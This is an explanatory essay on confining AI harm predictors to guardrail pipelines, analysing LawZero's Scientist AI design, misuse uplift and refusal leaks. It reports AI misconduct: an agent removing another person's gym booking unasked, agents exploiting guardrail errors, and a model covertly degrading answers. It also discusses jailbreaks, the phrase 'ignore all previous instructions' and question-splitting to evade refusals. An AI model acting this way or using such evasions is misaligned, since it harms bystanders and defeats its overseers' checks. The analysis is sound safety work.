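# Confining AI consequence predictors to internal oversight pipelines

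## What is a consequence predictor, and what does confining it mean?

A consequence predictor is an AI model that takes a description of a situation and an action and returns the probability of a stated outcome. Given a description of a hospital's computer network and a proposed software update, it might return a 1 in 1,000 chance that the update disables the pharmacy system. AI safety researchers want such models mainly as a check on AI agents, which are systems that choose and carry out their own steps towards a given goal. Before the agent acts, the predictor estimates the probability that the action would cause a particular harm, and ordinary software blocks the action if that probability is too high.

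Forecasts of harm can also help someone who is trying to cause it. Confinement is one way to reduce this risk. The predictor scores only the actions that a monitored agent proposes, and users cannot ask it their own questions. No paper appears to treat this exact arrangement on its own, but there is a fair amount of writing on the predictor and the check around it, mostly from LawZero, a non-profit AI safety laboratory in Montreal. Confinement is easiest to understand as a restriction on LawZero's design.

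One incident shows why the check should come before the action. *AI SAFETY* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) recounts, from press reports, that an Australian user asked a personal AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not verify who was cancelling a reservation, and it tested the weakness by removing the person at the front of the queue. The user had never asked it to remove anyone and told it to undo the change, which it could not do. A forecast that this step would take away another customer's place, made before the agent acted, might have prevented the removal, whereas a review of the logs would have come too late.

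### One action through the pipeline

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the predictor as a function Q that takes a context x and a true-or-false statement y and outputs a number Q(y | x) between 0 and 1. This number estimates the probability that y is true, given x and everything in the training data. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, y is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. Ordinary language models instead compute how likely words are to come next, so they can assign a high probability to a false sentence. Q is also stateless, which means it keeps no record of earlier queries and its output depends only on the current one. Q is a consequence predictor when x includes an action and y describes an outcome.

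The proposing agent is the AI agent whose intended actions the predictor scores before they happen. The scaffold is the ordinary code that passes each proposed action to the predictor and enforces the result. The guardrail is the check that blocks or escalates an action when its predicted risk of harm exceeds a threshold. The verdict is what the scaffold reports afterwards: allow, block, or escalate to a person. Usage varies in the literature. Lu and Bengio, for instance, use "scaffold" for the part that develops plans and proposes actions, and "harness" for a separate layer that handles enforcement.

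Lu and Bengio illustrate the check with an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. To adapt their example to a hospital, suppose an AI agent maintains the hospital's network and learns of a flaw in the server that carries test results from the laboratory to the wards. It proposes to install the vendor's patch at two in the morning. The agent has no permission to install anything itself and can only submit a proposal containing the command, the machine and the time.

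The scaffold inserts this proposal into a question that the designers worded in advance, such as "Given the network described here, what is the probability that an essential clinical service fails within three days if this change goes ahead?" The proposal supplies the change, but neither the agent nor anyone using it chooses the outcome. The scaffold runs through a short list of outcomes. For a patch, the natural outcomes Lu and Bengio name are that it repairs the vulnerability, interrupts an essential service, or introduces another security weakness. For each harmful outcome, the scaffold also poses a second question in which the server is left unchanged.

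The predictor returns only a probability for each question. Suppose it gives 0.97 for a successful repair and 1 in 1,000 for an interruption (every figure in the hospital example is invented). The scaffold then applies the threshold. If the action passes, the scaffold runs the command. If it fails, the scaffold either blocks the command or sends the proposal to the network engineer on duty, who decides. A single threshold separates only two cases, so a designer who wants all three verdicts needs a second one. The scaffold could then escalate actions whose predicted risk falls between the two thresholds and block those above the higher one. Lu and Bengio also allow the system to impose extra controls, request a revised plan or fall back on a safer option. In the hospital example, the scaffold could require a tested backup before the patch is installed.

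Someone has to define what counts as harm, and this is difficult because cases can be ambiguous. For example, a results portal that runs slowly for an hour may or may not count as the failure of an essential service. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail that accounts for this ambiguity. It generates the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimates the probability that an action violates at least one of them, and rejects the action if that probability is too high. The 2026 paper leaves the harmful event, H, for people to specify in natural language. It concedes that defining H well enough to withstand determined optimisation would arguably amount to solving the whole problem of aligning AI with human intentions. The paper's own results require less than that, because H affects only the guardrail and the analysis and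 is not a goal for the predictor.

### The threshold rule

In the 2025 version the guardrail compares the probability of harm with a fixed limit. That is simple, but it takes no account of what happens if the action does not go ahead. The 2026 version measures how much the action adds to the risk, and it does so in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of that. For an action, the quantity of interest is

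excess = logit P(harm | situation, action taken) − logit P(harm | situation, action not taken)

and the guardrail stops the action when the excess is at or above a threshold α. Strictly, Bengio and colleagues state the formula for a different choice, between releasing an answer and withholding it. Their sketch of the whole system applies the guardrail to candidate actions as well, of which releasing an answer is one.

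The formula also uses the "do" operator from causal inference, which marks that someone brings something about instead of merely observing it. For example, the hospital's past records might show that servers patched at two in the morning fail unusually often, because staff patch at that hour only when something is already going wrong. A guardrail that used this correlation to predict failures would block harmless patches. It needs the probability of failure if the hospital installs this patch, with everything else as it is.

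Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100,000 if the server stays as it is and 1 in 1,000 if the patch goes in tonight. The two logits are about −11.5 and −6.9, so the excess is about 4.6. For small probabilities, the excess is close to the natural logarithm of their ratio, which here is 100. A designer who will accept any rise in the odds smaller than tenfold would set α at about 2.3, and this patch would fail. The table applies that threshold to some variations.

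| Case | Harm if the hospital waits | Harm if it installs the patch | Excess | Result at α = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch tonight, nobody exploiting the flaw | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4.6 | Block or escalate |
| Patch a spare server first, then switch over | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 0.7 | Allow |
| Patch tonight, attackers already exploiting the flaw | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 | −3.0 | Allow |
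| Patch tonight on a server that is already failing | 100 in 1,000 | 101 in 1,000 | 0.01 | Allow |

The third case is the best argument for a comparison. The patch is just as risky as in the first case, so a fixed limit of, say, 1 in 10,000 would block it both times, even though the hospital is under attack in the third case. The comparison is also the only way the 0.97 probability of a successful repair enters the rule. The formula has no term for benefits, so a successful repair counts in the patch's favour only because leaving the flaw open could also lead to harm.

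The choice of baseline therefore matters. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the conservative option, but note that the threshold needs separate analysis when abstaining carries its own risks. They add that, for agents, the system needs a conservative default action to fall back on. If a hospital has an unpatched server, doing nothing may well be the dangerous choice, and the designers would have to decide whether the default is to leave the server alone, disconnect it, or call an engineer.

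The fourth case is more concerning because the patch adds about one chance in a thousand of an interruption, almost exactly what it adds in the first case, yet the excess is negligible because the background risk is so high. Log-odds measure proportional change, so a rule that uses them allows larger increases in risk where the risk is already high. The rule can also be too strict where the risk is tiny, since a rise from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 100 million also gives an excess of 4.6. The method can reduce this strictness because it clips all probabilities to a range that stops short of 0 and 1, which it does to avoid infinite values. If the lower limit were 1 in a million, both of those tiny probabilities would count as 1 in a million and the excess would be zero.

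A threshold for single actions also does not limit the combined effect of many actions. If increases in log-odds simply added up, ten patches with an excess of 0.5 each would all pass, even though their total of 5 would exceed the 4.6 that stopped the earlier patch. The 2026 paper therefore sets a second threshold for the whole deployment and states that meeting the single-action threshold, α, does not guarantee meeting the second. Anyone who builds the system must still work out how the small increases combine, perhaps by giving the agent a running risk budget. The 2026 paper also recommends setting α low enough to allow for errors in the predictor's estimates, and the 2025 paper likewise says that the limit should be stricter when a predicted probability is more uncertain.

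### From oracles to Scientist AI

The idea of a powerful AI that only answers questions is older than today's language models. Researchers call such a system an oracle, and Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined how to control and use one in their 2012 paper *Thinking Inside the Box*. An oracle can still affect the world because people act on its answers, though it should be safer than a machine that can act itself. Bengio and colleagues note that making the world more predictable might be a good strategy for an oracle that aims at long-run accuracy. Even without such an aim, a forecast can bring about what it describes. If several forecasts would each come true once published, something has to determine which one the oracle gives.

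The 2025 paper proposes Scientist AI, an attempt to build an oracle with no stake in the effects of its answers. The paper's 2026 successor describes earlier work on oracles as trying to contain a superintelligence that already existed. Scientist AI would instead be trained so that it is highly unlikely to develop preferences. Training uses a fixed body of data and never rewards the model for the effects of its predictions in the world. The data also distinguish claims from facts. For example, they record a company's statement that its product is safe as something the company said, and the predictor has to estimate whether the product is safe.

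The 2025 paper describes three uses: as a tool for human scientists, a guardrail on AI agents, and an aid to research on building more advanced AI safely. For the guardrail, it proposes adapting existing language models in the short term and training a new model from scratch in the long term.

The formal version followed in July 2026. Its central theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of H by more than the designers accept, even behind the guardrail. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with a similar error score, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. The paper argues that both quantities should be small, because causing a hard-to-reach harm would take many coordinated underestimates and nothing in the training rewards that coordination.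 It acknowledges that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. The paper is theoretical. It gives requirements for processing the training data but no algorithm that meets them, and it reports no trained system.

The theorem concerns harm that originates in the predictor, for instance through a pattern of false reassurances to the guardrail. The paper explicitly excludes misuse by people who use an honest predictor for harmful ends, so a predictor that satisfies every condition in the paper could still give a poisoner an accurate answer.

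LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors, is now trying to turn the proposal into a product. By mid-September 2026 it had secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments for a larger research team, a Berlin office and its own computing infrastructure in Canada, according to the technology news site BetaKit. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a book excerpt published in November 2026, LawZero will demonstrate its first working products in 2027, though the excerpt is promotional and the date is better read as a goal than a forecast. Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail that evaluates the actions of other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini.

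### What confinement adds

Using a predictor as a guardrail does not by itself confine it. A laboratory could also sell access to the same predictor, and LawZero has something close to this in mind. It describes the predictor as an interactive and "queryable" network of theories, and expects people to put questions to it. Its protection against misuse is to have the system abstain when an answer looks too harmful to release. Two of the three uses in the 2025 proposal, helping scientists and helping AI researchers, require that people be able to question the predictor.

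Confinement is a narrower choice about deployment, and it is not LawZero's plan. It keeps the training and the threshold rule but removes the query interface, meaning any channel through which a person or program can send the predictor a question of its own choosing. Only the scaffold can call the predictor, and it can send only one kind of question. In the hospital, the agent can propose a patch and the engineer can rule on an escalated one, but neither can ask which server failure would do the most damage, though a predictor good enough to judge the patch could probably give a useful answer.

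A consequence predictor is confined because of what people might do with its answers, even though the predictor itself may be honest and harmless. The word "confinement" can mislead readers who know the older literature on oracles, where the box was meant to protect people from the machine. Confinement matters more the better the predictor is, and a guardrail calls for a very good one. Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so that the AI cannot easily get round it.

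Confinement also restricts the question more than the input. The designers fix the outcome and the wording, but the description of the action still comes from the proposing agent, which may be working for someone whose intentions nobody has checked. The predictor remains a general model that could estimate the probability of almost any statement. Only the code around it and the people who control that code limit it to questions about patches and outages.

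## Why would a predictor of harm help someone who wants to cause it?

A guardrail and an attacker can use the same forecast for opposite purposes. Suppose an attacker with access to the hospital's network wants the wards to lose their test results and is considering four changes. The predictor estimates the chances of an interruption at 2 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000, 3 in 100 and 40 in 100 (again, invented figures). A guardrail with a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 would allow the first change and stop the other three. The attacker would choose the fourth.

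An attacker can reverse the log-odds rule just as easily, by looking for the action with the largest excess instead of blocking actions with a large one. The predictor stays the same, because the code that reads its output sets the preference for low numbers over high ones. Even a bare verdict gives an attacker some of this information, since they can keep whatever the guardrail blocks.

Making the predictor more cautious would not stop the attacker. If it multiplied its estimated odds of every harm by ten, the guardrail would block more actions, but the actions would still rank in the same order of predicted harm, so the attacker would still choose the fourth change.

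The two uses need accuracy in different ranges. A guardrail works near a low limit, where it has to distinguish a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm from 1 in 1,000, while an attacker wants to distinguish 5% from 60%. A predictor could in principle be accurate in only one of these ranges, though one that models the network accurately would probably be accurate in both. An attacker would also want probabilities that a guardrail doesn't need, such as the chance that staff notice within an hour, and a general predictor can estimate those too.

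### How much selection adds

Suppose 5% of the plans an attacker can think of would succeed, but the attacker cannot tell which and can try only one. An attacker who picks at random succeeds 5% of the time, however many plans are on the list. With a perfect predictor, the attacker succeeds whenever at least one plan on the list would work. If the plans succeed or fail independently, the probability of that is 1 − 0.95ⁿ for n plans, or 64% for 20 plans and 92% for 50. The predictor raises the attacker's chances by identifying a plan that would work, without making any of the plans better.

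An imperfect predictor gives some failing plans high scores and some working plans low ones. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 plans would work, and the attacker picks at random from those that score above a cut-off. A loose cut-off might pass 80% of the working plans and 10% of the failing ones. Then 40 working and 95 failing plans pass, so the attacker's pick works only about 30% of the time. With a stricter cut-off that passes half of the working plans and 1% of the failing ones, a plan that passes works about 72% of the time. But if the attacker has only a short list of plans, none may pass, and the attacker then has to pick from plans that scored below the cut-off.

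| How the attacker chooses | Chance that a promising plan works | Success with 20 plans | Success with 50 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | – | 5% | 5% |
| Loose cut-off | 30% | 28% | 30% |
| Strict cut-off | 72% | 38% | 60% |
| Perfect predictor | 100% | 64% | 92% |

Even the loose cut-off raises the chance of success more than fivefold, but the chance then levels off near 30% however many plans the attacker adds. With the strict cut-off, it keeps rising as the list grows. An attacker with many candidate plans can be more selective, so the predictor's value depends heavily on the number of plans to score.

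These figures overstate the attacker's advantage for two reasons. First, they hold only if the plans succeed or fail independently, and twenty variations on one idea may all fail for the same reason. If they all work or all fail together, the chance that at least one works is still 5%. Second, choosing the plan with the highest score favours plans that were scored too high by mistake, and a longer search finds more of them. Yoshua Bengio described a related problem in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that runs a podcast. He said that neural networks always make some errors, and that an agent optimising against a guardrail may find them. Such errors help an agent that only has to get past the guardrail, but they hurt an attacker because he needs the forecast to be right.

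### Forecasts in place of trials

An attacker can also learn which plans work by trying them, but failed attempts cost money and may alert the target. Suppose the attacker keeps drawing plans of which a share p would work, and each failure has a probability q of exposing the campaign. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

With p at 5% and q at 20%, this is about 21%. If half of all failures alert the hospital, it drops to just under 10%. If nobody would notice a failure, a patient attacker eventually succeeds without a predictor, and a forecast saves only time and money. Querying a predictor leaves no trace in the hospital's logs. Forecasts are therefore most useful where trials are expensive or conspicuous.

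*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* describes how models trained on biological data replace laboratory trial and error with predictions. For instance, researchers once needed animal experiments to learn which hosts a virus could infect, but models can increasingly predict this. These predictions save the same work whether the user is developing a vaccine or a weapon.

A predictor can also reduce the number of trials an attacker still needs. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio explains that a good probabilistic predictor can estimate an experiment's information gain, meaning how much its result would reduce uncertainty between competing theories. He is discussing scientific research, but someone who can risk only two or three attempts on a target could use the same estimates to choose the most informative ones. Bengio and colleagues recognise that some informative experiments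 are dangerous, and their 2025 proposal would have Scientist AI screen the experiments it helps to generate.

### The drug-discovery precedent

A well-known case of a harm score used in reverse comes from chemistry. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company, had a generative model that proposed molecules and other models that scored them. The scoring penalised predicted toxicity, so the toxicity model acted as a safety check on the generator. In 2021 the company was due to present at Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference on how scientific advances affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. This prompted Fabio Urbina and colleagues to ask how someone might misuse their system. They changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it, then ran the search.

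In under six hours, the system generated about 40,000 molecules. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and thousands of new structures, some with a higher predicted toxicity than VX. The team did not synthesise or test any of them, and withheld operational detail when it published the result in March 2022. King's College London, the university of co-author Filippa Lentzos, described the work as a thought experiment that became a computational proof in its announcement, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

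The experiment proved less than some of the alarm suggested. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of computational drug design, concludes that it showed how easily someone could redirect such a system and how productive the search then was. It did not show that the new molecules were as toxic as predicted. The selection problem is another reason for doubt, because a search for the most extreme scores will also collect the model's most extreme mistakes. The reappearance of VX suggests that the scores reflect real toxicity to some degree, although the training data may have contained similar compounds.

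Other researchers question how much a new weapon would add. In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) call the work a "wake-up call" but point out that established agents are easier to produce than new ones because chemists already know how to make them. They draw this point from a published reply, *No chemical killer AI (yet)*. Their assessment is not fully independent, as Cédric Invernizzi of Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory co-wrote both their paper and Urbina's. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) is more dismissive, calling the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and adding that the world already has enough of them. Urbina and colleagues thought their findings mattered for policy and, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to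 Make Chemical Weapons*, briefed the White House science office.

The sceptics may well be right about new nerve agents, but people who controlled both the score and the generator still turned a safety check into a search for harm with very little work. They needed the generator because the toxicity score alone would have had nothing to rank. A consequence predictor would be more flexible, because it could score any action that someone can describe in words, while a toxicity model predicts one property of a molecule.

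### From predictor to planner

With repeated queries, the predictor can also help an attacker who has no finished plan to build one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and having external code carry out the answers. Bengio similarly told 80,000 Hours that once the predictor can estimate whether an action will achieve a goal, asking it about many actions yields a policy, a rule for choosing what to do.

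An innocent example shows how this works. The hospital wants to move its results system to new servers without interrupting the service. The move has five stages with ten options at each, which makes 100,000 complete plans. A short program can avoid scoring them all:

1. It asks, for each of the ten opening steps, how likely the move is to succeed if it begins that way and a competent engineer handles the rest.
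2. It keeps the step with the highest probability and adds it to the description of the situation.
3. It asks the same question about the ten options for the next stage, and carries on until the plan is complete.

That takes 50 queries. If the program also carries out each step and adds the result to the next description, it can change the plan when something goes wrong, which makes the whole system an agent. To plan an interruption instead, its owner could keep the same loop and replace only the goal and the list of options. The method may miss the best plan, particularly where the predictor is wrong about how an early step affects later ones, but it can still be useful without finding it.

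Although the predictor keeps no record of earlier queries, a program can turn it into an agent by keeping that record and including it in each new question. Bengio and colleagues say that Scientist AI could be made into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations into the next query, and that they want to avoid this wherever they need a purely non-agentic system.

The full design could also help an attacker come up with options. The 2026 version includes an Explainer, a component that proposes statements relevant to a query so that the predictor can reason through them. Bengio and colleagues write that the system can return these statements with its answer to show how it got there. This makes the forecast easier for an honest user to check, but an attacker whose plan scores badly could use the same explanation to find the step that needs fixing.

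LawZero itself intends to turn its predictor into an agent. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the next stage after the guardrail is an agentic Scientist AI, in which one network answers questions about both which actions would achieve the user's goal and which would cause harm. He would train the two functions together so that the planning function does not learn to exploit errors in the safety function. Joint training may work for an agent that LawZero builds, but an outsider with access to the predictor could write their own agent loop and leave out the question about harm.

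The 2026 safety proof by Bengio and colleagues does not cover deliberate misuse, adversarial queries, or the safety of agentic systems built on the predictor. They argue that a more accurate predictor is safer, because the underestimates that would make it dangerous also make it less accurate. With a malicious user, however, greater accuracy makes the predictor more dangerous, because accurate answers help that user cause harm. Better training could therefore strengthen the case that the predictor is honest while also making it a more useful planning tool for such a user.

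Bengio acknowledges this gap. He told 80,000 Hours that catastrophe is now probably more likely to come from people using AI to concentrate power than from a loss of control, partly because he believes he has found a way to prevent that loss of control. His remedies for misuse are mostly political, including treaties and shared control of the most advanced systems.

### Why not use a weaker predictor?

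A guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so weakening the predictor to make it less useful to attackers could also make it a worse guardrail. A cleverer agent could find proposals whose harm the guardrail fails to foresee, which Bengio compares to a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training. An agent that learns from past rejections might even work out which harms the guardrail tends to miss. In the hospital, a weak predictor might foresee the harm of switching off the results server but not the harm of an innocuous-looking change to another system the server depends on.

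Theoretical work on filters supports the general worry. Ball, Gluch and colleagues argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, a filter with much less computing power than the model it protects cannot reliably catch every harmful request. Their result is about worst cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often a weaker guardrail would fail in ordinary use. It also concerns filters in general rather than predictors of consequences.

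Bengio tells 80,000 Hours that a less intelligent monitor can be outwitted, but also that a guardrail needs less computing power than the agent because it specialises in predicting harm. These claims are in some tension, though both could be true if a smaller model matched the agent at predicting harm. Such a model would cost less to train and run, but it would be no less useful to an attacker than a larger one, since the attacker wants it for those predictions.

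Narrowing the predictor's knowledge is more promising. A predictor with knowledge of only hospital networks would not help a poisoner, though it would still help someone attack a hospital network. The agent's range of tasks limits this approach, because an agent that can do almost any office job over the internet needs a guardrail that can predict almost any consequence.

### What a forecast does not supply

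The best objection to this argument is that most attackers lack things other than forecasts. A forecast doesn't give them materials or practical skill, and it doesn't give them plans unless they also have a planning loop or some other source of ideas. Suppose only 2 in 100 attackers could carry out even a good plan. Perfect selection from 20 candidate plans would then raise the overall chance of success from 0.1% to about 1.3%. That is still nearly a thirteenfold increase, but most attackers would fail for reasons that no forecast could fix.

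The history of chemical weapons supports the objection. *The Sarin shortcut* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) reports no publicly documented attempts by amateurs to make sarin or another nerve agent. It attributes this to tight controls on the ingredients rather than to a lack of chemical knowledge. For some biological toxins, the obstacle is effective delivery. A predictor cannot provide controlled chemicals or practice in a difficult technique, although it might spare someone some failed attempts.

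Controls on materials also make the predictor less useful, because they reduce the share of plans that would work. If they cut that share from 5% to 1 in 1,000, a plan rated promising under the strict cut-off in the earlier table would work less than 5% of the time, compared with 72% before, because false alarms would far outnumber working plans. Even a perfect predictor would have only a 2% chance of finding a working plan among 20 candidates, and would need about 1,000 candidates to reach 63%.

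The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists nevertheless argues that advances in AI, including generative AI, are shifting the balance. If generative models can suggest many ways round an obstacle, a predictor could help sort them, making the two more useful together than either alone. That is plausible, but similar fears have been wrong before. Brackmann and colleagues recall early concerns that 3D printing would let people evade export controls by making restricted equipment themselves, and found in 2022 that the technology had not developed as feared.

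The objection is much weaker for attacks on computer systems. Disrupting a hospital network, for example, doesn't require a controlled chemical. Candidate plans are only text or code, so an AI model can produce many of them, and an AI agent may be able to carry them out. Failed attempts can alert the defenders. Selecting among plans helps an attacker most under these conditions, and software agents are also an obvious place to put a guardrail. A predictor's practical value to an attacker is its marginal uplift, meaning the help it gives beyond what other tools already provide, including public AI models that can make their own forecasts.

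## What does removing the query interface take away from a malicious user?

An attacker must be able to query the predictor to get that help. Suppose anyone can query it, and someone wants to cut the hospital's wards off from their test results. This person could choose the questions, describe hypothetical situations, get numerical answers, make as many attempts as they can pay for, and keep some privacy. Confinement removes some of these advantages and only reduces others.

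Confinement stops outside users from choosing which questions the predictor answers. This is the most important loss for an attacker, who also wants forecasts that a guardrail never needs, such as whether the backup server would take over.

With an open interface, the attacker can also describe several hospitals they have never entered and ask which would take longest to recover. A confined predictor scores only the actions that an agent proposes in its working environment. This makes it harder, but not impossible, to get predictions about hypothetical situations. A proposed action that the scaffold blocks is itself hypothetical, and the agent might pass on a user's false description of the network.

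Numerical answers let an attacker rank plans. In the earlier example with four changes, an attacker who picks at random succeeds about 11% of the time, while one who sees the numbers picks the last change and succeeds 40% of the time. Confinement withholds the numbers, but a user may still see the verdicts. An attacker who uses them to pick at random from the three changes that the guardrail stops succeeds about 14% of the time. The verdicts help the attacker little here because the guardrail's limit is far below the probabilities that interest an attacker.

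Removing the query interface slows repeated attempts. The planning loop described earlier needed 50 queries, which a program could send to an open interface in minutes. Under confinement, an agent would have to make 50 proposals, and the operator could stop the agent after several were blocked in a row.

A malicious user also has less privacy. With an open interface, only the company running it could log the queries. When a confined predictor scores an agent's proposals on a hospital's network, the hospital can keep a record. The record helps only if someone reads it and that person isn't working with the attacker.

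These limits apply to outsiders. Someone who steers the agent can still influence what the predictor scores, and some employees may be able to bypass the scaffold.

### Four ways to run the same predictor

Confinement is the most restrictive of four access arrangements. Open queries let anyone ask anything. Automatic refusal also lets anyone ask, but the system withholds answers it predicts would be dangerous. Vetted access lets only approved people ask, and confinement lets no outsiders ask.

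| What a malicious user gets | Open queries | Automatic refusal | Vetted access | Confinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Any | Any that the system will answer | Any, once approved | None |
| Hypothetical situations | Yes | Yes, within the same limits | Yes, once approved | Only through an agent's proposals |
| Numerical answers | Yes | Yes, unless it refuses | Yes | No, at most a verdict |
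| Repetition | As much as they can pay for | The same, unless there is a risk budget | The same, but heavy use may attract attention | Only as fast as the agent makes proposals |
| Privacy from the operator | Depends on the log | Depends on the log | Little, as the operator knows who they are | Little, if someone reviews the proposals |
| Use to honest outsiders | Full | Most questions | Full for those approved | None directly |

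Automatic refusal relies on judging each question and vetting on judging each person, so both fail when an attacker looks like an honest user. Confinement does not require telling the two apart because it denies all outsiders access to the predictor, including honest ones.

Vetting also reduces the number of attackers who reach the predictor, but it doesn't limit what each of them can do with it. If 10 out of 100,000 applicants are malicious and vetting rejects nine of them, the tenth still gets nearly everything that an open interface offers. Operators can combine vetting with other arrangements, such as automatic refusal, to limit what the tenth applicant could learn.

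### LawZero's rule for refusing

In LawZero's design, the predictor itself supplies the forecasts on which a refusal rests. LawZero illustrates the rule with a user who asks whether doing X, Y and Z would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The system handles the question in four steps:

1. The predictor estimates that the plan has a 55% chance of success. The scaffold holds this number back.
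2. The scaffold asks how likely it is that releasing the 55% to the user would lead to a harm on the designers' list. The predictor answers 30%.
3. The scaffold asks how likely the same harm is if it releases nothing.
4. The scaffold compares the last two probabilities. If releasing the number adds too much risk, it returns "noprediction" in place of the 55%.

The 55% is the chance that the steps work for someone who carries them out. The 30% also depends on who is asking, whether they would carry out the steps, and whether they need the answer to do so.

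LawZero considers a 30% chance of harm clearly too high for a deadly toxin, but it gives no figure for the baseline in step 3, and the result can depend on that baseline. Suppose the chance of harm without an answer is 1 in 1,000. The excess in log-odds is then about 6.1, well above the threshold of 2.3 from the hospital example, and the system refuses. Now suppose the user has revealed so much preparation that the predictor puts the chance of harm at 25% even without an answer. The excess is then only about 0.25, so the same rule would release the forecast, even though this adds five percentage points to the risk of a poisoning. As with the failing server in the hospital example, a high background risk makes the increase look small. A designer could prevent this with a fixed limit on the total probability of harm, like the one in the 2025 version of the guardrail.

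The rule also relies on the predictor's estimate of who is asking. If only a malicious user could cause the harm, its probability cannot exceed the probability that the user is malicious. A 30% estimate of harm therefore implies that at least three in ten people who ask this question in this context mean harm. That may be reasonable for a question about making a deadly toxin. But nearly everyone who asks whether a patch will interrupt a server is an engineer, so the estimated probability of harm is tiny and the system answers, even when the user is one of the rare attackers.

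LawZero expects familiar jailbreaks to work less well on its system than on a language model. The predictor isn't trained to follow instructions, so a command to ignore all previous instructions would enter the system only as a record that someone wrote those words. This plausibly offers some protection, though LawZero says it needs more study. Bengio and colleagues expect partial robustness to such attacks, but their safety proof does not cover them. An attacker might not need commands, since a convincing false account of who they are could lower the estimated harm. We can't yet say how well the predictor would discount such accounts without a trained system to test.

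### What a refusal reveals

Under LawZero's rule, whether the system refuses depends on the probability it would otherwise release. If the toxin plan had only a 1% chance of success, releasing that number would probably do less harm, so the system might release it. A user who knows the rule can therefore take "noprediction" as a hint that the plan is promising.

If the system refused to answer for 80% of the plans that would work and 10% of the rest, the refusals alone would be as useful to the attacker as the rather imprecise predictor with the loose cut-off in the earlier table, which has the same rates.

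The threshold rule does not penalize this leak. It compares the harm from releasing an answer with the harm from returning "noprediction", and the latter already includes the effects of anything a user learns from the refusal. An informative refusal therefore makes releasing the answer look better by comparison. Here too, withholding may not be the conservative option.

The system could avoid the leak by basing its decision on the question alone. Every question about making the toxin would get "noprediction", whether or not the plan would work, so a refusal would reveal only which subjects are off limits. But the system would also refuse more people who have legitimate reasons to ask, such as a laboratory safety officer who wants to know whether an accident could produce the toxin.

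Another option is to hide the refusal behind a deliberately poor answer. Anthropic tried something similar with its model Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to aicentral in *Grounded*, the model gave weaker answers, without telling the user, when it classified a request as work on developing frontier language models. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's long technical documentation. Developers discovered the behaviour within hours, and within two days Anthropic apologised and promised to make every such restriction visible. For a predictor, a deliberately poor answer would be a false probability. An innocent user might act on it, and giving it would undermine the honesty that LawZero's training is meant to produce.

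### Harmless questions that add up

A rule that judges one question at a time can miss a harmful series of questions. Suppose a user asked separately about each of the three steps in the toxin plan, assuming each time that the earlier steps had worked. None of the questions would need to mention a toxin. If the answers were 80%, 83% and 83%, the user could multiply them to get the 55% that the system withheld.

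A question about how to attack a hospital is even easier to split into harmless-looking parts. Hospital staff have good reason to ask which systems depend on the results server, how long it takes to restart, and when the fewest engineers are on duty. An attacker who had all three answers would know what to disable and when.

The system that Bengio and colleagues describe can optionally consider past queries when it judges a new one. They suggest that a risk budget could accumulate over time or reset after each episode, and they leave the choice to future work. If the budget resets, a patient user can start again. If it accumulates, it has to be tied to a person, because someone with five accounts would otherwise have five budgets. Several people who divide the questions among themselves would be even harder to detect, and an attacker can also get some of the answers from a textbook.

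Confinement avoids most of this problem because outsiders cannot freely choose questions to combine. Small actions can still add up to a large harm, but the scaffold receives an agent's proposals in order and can judge each one in light of earlier ones.

### How well public safeguards hold

No public service appears to run LawZero's refusal rule, so the closest evidence comes from language models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests their safeguards by trying to defeat them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of this work. For every system they tested, the testers found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

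The best safeguards had nonetheless improved. AISI tested two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than 7 hours in the later one, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. However, biological misuse is one of the best-defended subjects, and simple, widely available attacks still worked on some recent systems. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, also describes safeguards as uneven and credits the progress to targeted investment by companies.

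A more capable model is not automatically harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, AISI found that general capability explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness. LawZero's design might gain more robustness from capability, because its refusals depend directly on how well the predictor forecasts harm. The expert time needed to find jailbreaks may also become a weaker barrier, since AISI announced an automated technique in February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

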